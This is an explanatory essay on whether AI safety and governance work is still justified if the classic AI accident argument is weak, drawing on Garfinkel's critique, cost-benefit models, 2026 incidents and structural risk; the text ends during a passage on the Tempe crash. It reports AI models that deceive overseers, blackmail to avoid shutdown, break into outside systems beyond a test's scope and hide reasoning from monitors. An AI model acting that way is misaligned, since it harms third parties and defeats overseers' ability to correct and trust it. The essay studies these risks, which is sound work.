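# Is work on AI safety and AI governance still worth doing if the classic accident argument is weak?

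## The accident argument, the objections to it, and the question they leave

AI safety is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers intend, and on checking that they do. AI governance is work on the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use those systems. Many people entered the two fields in the 2010s because they had come to believe that a very capable AI system with slightly wrong goals would probably escape human control and wreck civilisation. They had read this argument in the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, or in the earlier essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Many of them were also longtermists, who think that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. For longtermists, the worst outcome is an existential catastrophe,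 meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

Ben Garfinkel was one of these people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) first drew him to the subject, and he became a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Then he went back over the argument and found it much weaker than he remembered. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), he told a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) that the published case was not decisive. He explained his objections at length in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded about a year before it was published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He stayed in the field, though, and did not think others should leave. This raises the question of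 what the work is for if the argument that drew people to it doesn't hold up.

### How the argument runs

The accident argument starts with someone building an AI system about as clever as a person. Because the system is software, its owners can make it think faster by running it on more computing power. It can also do AI research, including research on itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In the classic versions, a single system goes from human level to far above it in very little time, and so ends up well ahead of every person and every other machine.

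That system has some goal, which its designers have probably got slightly wrong, because people find it hard to say exactly what they want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the old example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. Newspaper critics often object that a truly intelligent machine would know its makers meant something else. Bostrom answers that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a machine might understand what people wanted and still pursue something different.

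A small error becomes deadly because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it helps to stay switched on, acquire resources, get smarter, and stop anyone from changing the goal. In the standard example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system seizes the world's resources and stops anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. Proponents use the example to show how a harmless-sounding goal can turn lethal when something competent enough pursues it, not as a forecast. The designers notice the mistake and try to correct it, but the system resists and wins because it plans, persuades and predicts better than they do.

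This would be an accident, meaning harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. Misuse risk is harm from people deliberately using AI for bad ends, such as using a drug-design system to invent chemical weapons. Structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes incentives and competition, even if no system fails and no one means harm. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse and treat misaligned goals as a separate pathway, whereas Garfinkel counts misaligned goals as accidents, along with plainer failures like a self-driving car veering off the road. Swoboda and colleagues also reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which excludes a permanent worldwide tyranny. A person can worry about such a tyranny without accepting any of the accident argument.

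### Would it happen suddenly?

Garfinkel began his 2018 critique with the state of the evidence. Two authors had written almost everything published on existential accidents, most of it before the rise of deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data). This work relied on toy examples and on loosely defined concepts like "optimisation power". Few sceptics had written a careful rebuttal, and many AI researchers who encountered a summary of the argument just found it implausible. These facts don't show that the argument is wrong, but they are a reason to look for mistakes, and Garfinkel thought he found them in three places.

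In the best-known discussions of the intelligence explosion, the starting point is a human-level machine and the question is how fast it would improve. Garfinkel asked Lempel and colleagues to consider what the world looks like on the day that machine arrives. In the picture he finds behind the classic texts, AI has changed rather little by then, with some self-driving cars and some programs that read medical scans. Then, perhaps within a month, somebody has a "brain in a box", a single program with roughly the whole range of human abilities.

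He thinks abilities are more likely to arrive piece by piece. Each year AI systems take on some new tasks, and they gradually become more general, work for longer stretches and need less supervision. By the time one system can do everything a person can do, it may already be far better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems will exist. Or, as his colleague Eric Drexler argued, specialised systems may keep outperforming general ones, so that general systems never matter very much.

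If progress goes like that, people can see problems coming. They don't always act in time. Garfinkel's own example is climate change, which was foreseen but handled badly, though he thinks the world is much better off with the forecast than it would be if the climate had changed overnight without warning. Safety problems also appear in weak systems, where the damage is limited, before they appear in strong ones. Engineers can try a fix, find that it stops working as systems improve, and try another. They will also have AI tools to help them.

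Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic argument at below 10 per cent, and called the number somewhat made up. But he thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the world would eventually change radically faster than it does now. If it did, he put the chance that the shift would take two years or less at under 5 per cent.

Several researchers at Yudkowsky's institute expect AI to progress in much more sudden jumps. Their favourite evidence is human evolution. Few generations, and probably few mutations, separate the humans who went to the moon from ancestors who could make only the crudest tools. They think intelligence may have thresholds, and that AI may cross one. Garfinkel said a worked-out version of this argument would do more than anything else to change his mind, and that he knew of nobody who had published more than a page on it. He also granted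 that anyone who expects human labour to be irrelevant within ten years has to expect some kind of jump.

In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel made a more specific objection. Modern AI systems improve when developers use large amounts of computation and data to train them, and code plays a secondary role, whereas in the old picture a program rewrites its own code and immediately becomes smarter. This is a strong objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion in an afternoon. It is a much weaker objection to a loop in which AI systems do the research and each new generation takes months to train, and a defender of the accident argument could still accept that slower pace.

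### Goals and abilities grow together

The classic texts also describe a deadline. Engineers keep making machines more intelligent while others try to work out how to give them good goals, and disaster follows if the intelligence comes first. Garfinkel thinks this misdescribes how people make things. In a thermostat, a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts the current gives the device both its "goal" of a steady temperature and its ability to keep one. Much of machine learning is similar. In reinforcement learning, where developers reward a system for some actions and not others, the system starts out behaving more or less at random, and its aims and skill develop in the same process.

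His longer example is a robot that cleans houses. If its developers write code that rewards it for removing dust, the robot will throw out valuables because they are dusty and rip open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. More rules won't help much, since nobody can write down in code what counts as rubbish. The robot might instead learn from people's feedback, or from watching people clean. Researchers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, were working on these methods. Nobody has a robot worth selling until the methods work, so there is no separate deadline for alignment research.

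Garfinkel himself points out a gap in this argument. Alignment methods could become good enough to make a product sellable before they are good enough to make it safe, a situation he calls an "unhappy valley". Developers would notice very early in training that a robot was obsessed with dust. If an AI system that plans cities made harmful choices, the harm could be much harder to see, and its developers might believe it was doing what they wanted.

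In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread from 2020, a reader suggested to Garfinkel that if goals and abilities do develop together, developers might find that the only powerful systems they can build have bad goals. That would be worse than having to choose the right goal in time. Garfinkel answered that no sane person would have a reason to deploy such a system. The remaining danger would be a state that wanted a doomsday machine as a deterrent, or a group that wanted to destroy the world, and he thought both unlikely. This is a good answer as long as the developers can tell that the goals are bad, and the city planner case gives reason to doubt that they can.

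### Counting designs

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most possible goals. Garfinkel disputes the step from "most possible systems would be dangerous" to "the systems people build will probably be dangerous", but he does not really dispute the claim itself.

His example is an aeroplane whose windows could each be open or shut. Ten windows have 1,024 possible arrangements, and only one has every window shut. Nobody concludes that airliners will fly with their windows open. The proportions would give a forecast if people picked aeroplane designs at random, but they don't. To predict a technology, one has to look at the process that selects the design and ask whether it favours harmless versions.

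In 2023 he gave a second illustration on the podcast Hear This Idea. A developer uses feedback to teach a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. If a million more forks are added beyond that point, with branches running to Antarctica and into space, almost every preference the train could have about its journey involves going past the stopping point, but the training is no harder than before.

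With AI, developers do the selecting by giving feedback and watching what happens. Small changes to a neural network's parameters tend to produce small changes in its behaviour, so Garfinkel expects developers to end up with something close to what they intended, which is very far from a machine that kills people for their atoms. This argument is weakest on robustness, a subject on which he said he was no expert, because a system's behaviour can change a lot when its surroundings do. In 2020 the result was mostly incompetence, such as a car trained on good roads sliding off an icy one. The frightening case is a system that stays competent in new surroundings but turns out to have a goal its developers didn't intend.

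### Systems that hide their aims

Some safety researchers had begun to argue that training could produce this result by itself, which they called mesa-optimisation. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans invented contraception. In the same way, a system that developers reward for one thing might come to pursue another. If it were clever enough, it would then have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. This looks like a serious problem for Garfinkel, who is counting on early warnings, because such a system would avoid giving them.

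His reply to Lempel and colleagues again depends on gradual progress. If there are millions of AI systems in the world, at every level of ability, some will attempt deception and be bad at it. Adults constantly catch children lying, and a person probably has to practise lying to become good at it. His one real example was a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't. If training tends to produce deceivers, developers should meet many small or failed deceptions before they meet one that could end the world. He added that the treacherous turn explains why tests might miss a murderous system, but not why anyone would have built one.

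This is a decent argument, but the gripper supports less of it than he suggests. The gripper had hit on a pose that fooled the camera. It was not keeping quiet about a plan. So the case is evidence that crude cheating comes to light early, and strategic concealment might not. Garfinkel accepts that his whole reply gets weaker as progress gets faster, since there are then fewer systems to learn from, less time to learn, and less resemblance between one generation and the next. (By 2026 there was evidence on misaligned behaviour that neither side had in 2020.)

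In 2023 he returned to the subject and considered a system that developers penalise every time it does anything violent or deceptive. The system might end up with no inclination to violence, or it might avoid violence only where someone could punish it. He thought his colleagues dismissed the first outcome too quickly, and he used their own comparison with evolution to argue against them. Natural selection worked against human violence only some of the time and quite often favoured it, yet most people still recoil from killing. They would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for ten dollars, even if nobody would ever know. Feedback to an AI system could be far more consistent than natural selection was. Still, he told Hear This Idea that he would "absolutely not recommend" going ahead on the assumption that the first outcome will occur.

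### What defenders reply

One reply is that people over-applied the old arguments, which were not themselves wrong. On this view, any case for AI risk needs orthogonality, instrumental convergence and, eventually, very fast progress, but these are only an outline. Early writers mistook it for the whole case, and later writers have been filling it in with reasons to think that actual training methods will produce dangerous goals. Garfinkel mostly agrees. He accepts the orthogonality thesis and objects only to what people inferred from instrumental convergence, but he thinks the premise of a sudden jump may well be false.

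A reader of the 2020 thread asked Garfinkel whether a lead of a few months might be enough if the first highly general system took charge of a collection of specialised ones. Garfinkel said smooth progress makes it harder to see how one group gets far ahead, but he didn't know how smooth it had to be. The reader also doubted that several misaligned systems would keep each other in check. Garfinkel agreed, saying that gorillas should not count on wars between human communities to protect them. So he thinks gradual progress is safer because people get warnings and practice, and he takes little comfort from there being many systems instead of one.

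Two more of that reader's points are difficult to answer. A system that has become the most powerful agent on Earth is in a situation no training run can reproduce, so its good behaviour in training may be weak evidence of how it will act then. And a system that is willing to gather power will, other things being equal, get more done than one that holds back, so competition between developers could favour it. The aeroplane comparison fails here because no airline gains anything by flying with its windows open, whereas a firm might gain a lot from a system that is slightly too inclined to acquire resources.

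### Ten times less likely, and still worth the work

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that his credence in existential accidents had fallen roughly tenfold. He had grown more concerned about other ways AI could matter in the long run, including war and the locking-in of early decisions, but not by enough to offset this drop. His remaining worry about accidents rested on the very general thought that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will be far more powerful, and the danger may grow with that power.

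In the 2020 thread he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He knew this was low for his field, but said it was still more than high enough to justify a lot of work. By 2023 his figure for this century was in the low to middle single digits, while 20 per cent was not an unusual estimate among people working on the long-term effects of AI. Citing only the tenfold fall leaves out this later rise. He doesn't put much trust in any of these numbers, because nobody knows what probability to start from or how far each piece of evidence should move it.

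Garfinkel's reason for carrying on was modest. In 2018 he said he knew of no "slam-dunks for improving the future", so an area with even a few plausible routes to doing so compared well with most alternatives. The area was also extremely neglected, since by his count fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. He later observed that *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on that sort of research.

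He thought a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long run would probably do well to take up alignment, but he would not have told someone drawn to biology to give up work on pandemics for it. He also warned against "justification drift", where a community keeps its conclusion while its stated reasons change. The neglect he described was that of 2018 and 2020, so that part of his case is the most likely to be out of date.

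### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel argued in 2018 that AI's enormous importance, whether or not it kills anyone, does not by itself make working on it a good way to improve the future. He agrees that the future matters, that technology will transform it, and that AI will probably transform it more than most technologies.

A technology can transform the world without giving longtermists the leverage they need, which is the chance that present action changes the future in a way that is lasting and foreseeably good. Leverage requires an outcome that could still go either way and that will last once it is settled. An Englishman in 1780 might have seen industry coming and wanted it to go well for people alive today, but it is very hard to name anything he could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. The same is true of people who were around for the beginnings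 of the wheel, steel or electricity.

Competition accounts for much of the Englishman's helplessness. Garfinkel's more extreme case is the spread of farming. Farming peoples could feed more people from the same land and take territory from hunter-gatherers, so farming spread even though some evidence suggests people often preferred the older way of life. A far-sighted tribe that refused to farm would have been pushed aside. AI might be different if one group gets so far ahead that it has no competitors left, or if institutions that run on software turn out to be more stable than human ones. Sudden progress concentrated in one place makes the accident argument frightening, but it would also give a few people today real influence over how things turn out, so gradual progress reduces some of the danger and some of that influence.

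Accidents may still pass the leverage test. In 2023 Garfinkel argued on the Hear This Idea podcast that safety is unlike most great historical changes because nearly everyone shares the goal of keeping AI systems from doing things no one wants. If researchers find reliable ways to make systems safe, or just to identify the unsafe ones, people will use them, and the world could become lastingly safe. If developers release dangerous systems before then, the harm could be permanent. More safety research and less haste clearly help. He had no comparable account for the decline of democracy or the mishandling of AI systems' moral status, though he thought both likelier than a catastrophic accident and gave each a probability of perhaps more than 10 per cent.

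So the most likely harm is not necessarily the best one to work on. In an invented example, a research programme that removed a tenth of a 2 per cent risk would lower the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, while one that removed a hundredth of a 15 per cent risk would lower it by only 0.15 points.

### Three things "weak" can mean

People who call the accident argument weak can mean quite different things, and they don't always say which.

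They may mean that the argument has gaps. Garfinkel compares it to a published proof in which a reader spots a doubtful assumption and a missing step. The reader should stop relying on the proof but shouldn't conclude that the theorem is false, because somebody may be able to repair the proof. In 2023 he expected further scrutiny to make people less worried on the whole, but he gave maybe a 10 per cent chance that filling in the gaps would show the arguments to be very strong. This leaves the question of how much to do about a danger that no one has established or ruled out. Part of the answer is surely to find out more, which is itself a kind of safety research.

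People who call the accident argument weak may mean that a catastrophe is improbable. Gaps in the argument don't show this by themselves. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent before finding the gaps is still near 50 per cent. Someone who started at one in a thousand should probably go up a little on hearing the argument, even with its gaps, since most imagined dangers never get an argument that good. Garfinkel's low estimates come partly from the gaps, and partly from his sceptical starting point and his expectation of gradual progress. Anyone who shares his estimates has to decide whether reducing a small chance of an enormous loss is a better use of money and people than preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

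Or they may mean that people are already solving the problem. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that there are strong incentives for bridges not to fall down, and that people generally tend to work out a technology's safety problems as they go along. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that this kind of plain reasoning deserves real weight, especially against arguments that depend on slippery concepts. But it is an odd reason to stop working on safety, since bridges stay up because engineers keep working on them. If accidents are unlikely because researchers and companies are dealing with them, they stay unlikely only while that work continues. The question is then whether one more researcher or one more law would add anything to what developers will do anyway to protect their business.

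The weakness of the accident argument, in any of these senses, doesn't count against misuse or structural risk. Someone can use AI to make a weapon, and two governments can frighten each other into a war, without a runaway system. Garfinkel made the same point about instability, which he thought did not hinge on "these prickly arguments about AI safety". But these harms still have to pass the test that the Englishman of 1780 failed.

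## If a small chance of catastrophe remains

The test that the Englishman of 1780 failed doesn't apply to people who care only about those alive today, because their work doesn't have to change the distant future. If AI might kill them, reducing that risk is worth money to them for the same reason a seat belt is. This is the simplest reason to stay in the field. Even if the argument for catastrophe is weak, a small risk can remain, and rich countries already spend heavily to reduce small risks of death.

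In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit it. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

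He also needs a price for risk, and uses American government agencies' figure of about $10 million per "statistical life". The figure comes from what people will pay for slightly more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

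### Jones's model

One person stands in for the whole population and divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, either AI kills everyone or life goes on. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar spent there does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

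s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones uses figures he considers cautious, with η at 0.01, δ at 1 per cent and V at 180, and gets 1.8 per cent of GDP.

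The full model also needs a curve for how risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone does, and that each extra dollar removes a fixed proportion of whatever removable risk is left. In his baseline the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The welfare of future generations counts for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67 per cent. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time:

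| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, still with no weight on future generations. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. Most of the zeros came from runs in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

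In Jones's model, if the risk is 0.1 per cent a decade and everything else stays at the baseline, the best amount to spend is nothing. Garfinkel's 2020 estimate for the century works out at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly, so it would not justify any spending under those assumptions. His higher 2023 estimate, 4 per cent over the rest of the century, would be roughly half a per cent a decade, and at that level the best amount to spend is 8.3 per cent of GDP.

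The percentages themselves are also a problem, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the value of all a person's remaining years with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If one counts all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend there is also zero. The short formula still supports spending about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year (some $50 billion for the United States), down from 1.8 per cent.

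These two answers are so far apart because they rest on different guesses about what the money achieves. Jones's curve implies a very pessimistic view of early spending. America's annual GDP is around $29 trillion, and on his curve the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the thousandth billion. If there are cheap things to do first, as there usually are in a young field, some spending pays for itself even when the risk is low.

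### A worked example

Suppose that each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. At $10 million a life, getting rid of that risk is worth $10,000 to each person, or $3.4 trillion to a country of 340 million. No research programme is going to get rid of it. But a programme that removes one-hundredth of it is worth $34 billion. The same sum at other levels of risk, and for better and worse programmes, comes out like this:

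| Risk of death | Value of removing all of it | Removing a thousandth | Removing a hundredth | Removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $340 billion | $340 million | $3.4 billion | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | $3.4 billion | $34 billion | $340 billion |
| 1% | $34 trillion | $34 billion | $340 billion | $3.4 trillion |

The figure of $34 billion appears three times. Removing a tenth of a 0.01 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as removing a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk. So a person who has decided that the accident argument is weak, and has cut their estimate of the risk tenfold as Garfinkel did, still has to estimate how effective the work is. If it turns out to be ten times as effective as they had assumed, it is worth as much as they thought before they cut their estimate.

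These figures are benefits, which must be weighed against a programme's cost. On Jones's baseline curve, removing a hundredth of the total risk would cost about $840 billion, far more than the $34 billion benefit. If the same reduction cost $10 billion, it would be well worth funding. Nobody has measured which cost is closer to the truth.

### Ordinary government arithmetic

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the rules that American agencies already follow to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about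 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures the US government could take, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with the lowest official value of a life ($7 million) and the highest official discount rate (7 per cent a year), they get a benefit of $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans who are already alive. With inputs they consider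 more reasonable, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

Most of this money would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so only part of the $646 billion benefit can be credited to AI work. To be worth $10 billion under the same assumptions, the AI work has to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. If the risk from AI is 0.1 per cent over the decade, that means removing about 1.5 per cent of it. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, the bottom of Garfinkel's old range, it means removing about 15 per cent, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

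So the economic case for spending billions on AI safety holds even if we lose much of our confidence in the accident argument, because it applies at risks that most people would call negligible. Somewhere below that level of risk, it holds only if the work is very effective.

### What happened in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed, among other things, whether its systems might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody gave them. It rated the danger "low". A blog post on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the previous rating was "very low".

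METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. The result is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but offers little reassurance about their successors, because developers are trying to make models more capable.

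A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI systems that do AI research, the slower version of the intelligence explosion that Garfinkel's objections don't refute. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low here too, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

There were also real failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and it was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*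 (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during another organisation's tests. Those testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online.

People disagree about what these incidents are evidence of. Anthropic called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, according to a list of complaints about the company reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026). A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation does excuse a good deal of its behavior. It explains less in the AISI case, where the testers had provided the internet access on purpose. Even there, the model was pursuing the goal it had been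 given, by means nobody had approved, which is some way from having a secret aim of its own. But the AI in the paperclip thought experiment also pursues the goal it was given by means nobody approved.

These were largely the small, early failures that Garfinkel had predicted, and people did respond to them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI stopped its most dangerous tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring test runs as they happened. By October it could resume most of its work. But the warnings did not always come promptly. One of the four break-ins happened in January and was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

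His optimism also depends on people being able to see what the systems are doing, and this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested new models for AISI before release and looked at how easily a monitor could catch them misbehaving. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, but the newer models more often solve hard problems without writing it out and, when asked, are better at controlling what it shows. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "Alignment is not solved".

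The results on alignment training are mixed. Earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test of this kind fell to about zero. This is encouraging because the training was quite unlike the test. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score but not the model's results on separate audits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that identical alignment training can give two models different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Developers can use this to get better results, but it is also a problem for Garfinkel's view that feedback will usually produce something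 close to what developers intended.

Some people who work on these systems are much more pessimistic than he is. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that companies are racing to build systems smarter than any human, with drives that may diverge from those of their overseers. Benton mentions an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had nothing as severe. He expects much worse to come if the pace continues and the industry doesn't prioritize safety more.

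The failures of 2026 fit Garfinkel's forecast better than they fit the original accident argument, in which there is no recovering from the first serious failure. But they are a poor reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. The warnings he was relying on came, but the tools for noticing the next ones are getting worse. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", which is the kind of jump Garfinkel thinks unlikely. Someone who put the risk at 0.1 per cent at the start of 2026 should probably have put it higher by the end, though reaching Benton's level of alarm would take further argument about what more capable systems will do.

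### Can a small enough number justify anything?

A common objection to this reasoning is that anyone can invent a tiny probability of an enormous disaster and then demand money to prevent it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

Shulman and Thornley think a version of this complaint is right about longtermism. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction justifies extreme sacrifices by people living now. Governments might have to build sealed underground colonies that could restart civilisation after a catastrophe, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would never accept this, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy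 on the longtermist argument. They also think governments don't need it, because policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

When only living people count, the amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe shrinks along with its probability. At $10 million a life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth one cent to each person and $3.4 million to the whole United States, so a tiny probability can't justify enormous spending. A 0.1 per cent risk is also not unusual for a government to deal with, since agencies base the value of a life on how people treat risks of about one in 10,000.

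The charge that the figures are invented is harder to answer. Officials can count the roughly 41,000 Americans killed in car accidents each year, but nobody can count AI catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley note that AI experts' survey answers changed implausibly with small changes in the wording. Their own estimate of how much their programme would help is also a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They reply that the estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as the true figures exceed some low value. That reply works for the risk, where the required value is low, but it works less well for the benefit of AI research, because such research could also do harm, as it did when an AISI test for danger harmed real people.

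### What one more person adds

The table gives values for whole programmes, but somebody choosing a career or making a grant needs to know what the next researcher will add. Suppose that the $34 billion programme employs 1,000 people. Each contributes $34 million on average, which would justify almost any salary. But the first few hundred have probably taken the most promising problems. If the last person to join contributes a hundredth of the average, or $340,000, that might not cover their salary and computing power. Jones's curve also shows diminishing returns, since spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk and spending a second removes only a quarter.

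This objection is serious for anyone planning to do what a large company is already doing, but it is weaker where companies have little reason to act. A developer that takes a risk gets the profits, while most of the danger falls on other people. Jones thinks the result is "almost certainly" inefficient without intervention, and he suggests asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

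The case for diminishing returns also assumes that researchers are working through a fixed set of problems. In AI safety the problems keep changing. For example, a method that monitors a model by reading its reasoning loses value if the next model doesn't write its reasoning down. A newcomer in 2026 may therefore find as much to do as one in 2020 did, although many more people now share the work.

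The average may be a poor guide for governance work, because a single rule change can affect what everyone else can check. In October, METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything. Someone who negotiates similar access for the next ten reviews may reduce the risk more than another researcher would, even one much better at machine learning.

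## Harm with no one at fault: a car crash and nuclear deterrence

Most safety research tries to make a particular AI system safer, or the company that builds it more careful. Sometimes this hardly helps, because the risk would be about the same whatever any one person did. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off.

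Their historical example is the First World War. One well-known reading is that Europe's railways helped cause it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as their engineers intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this view of risk a structural perspective, and they apply it in two directions. Competition and career pressure can lead people to build or use AI dangerously, as in their example of a fatal car crash. AI can also change circumstances so that careful, well-meaning people take risks they would otherwise have avoided, as in their example of nuclear deterrence.

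### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected her early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision. In their account, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

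That was in February 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months later. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports only part of the story.

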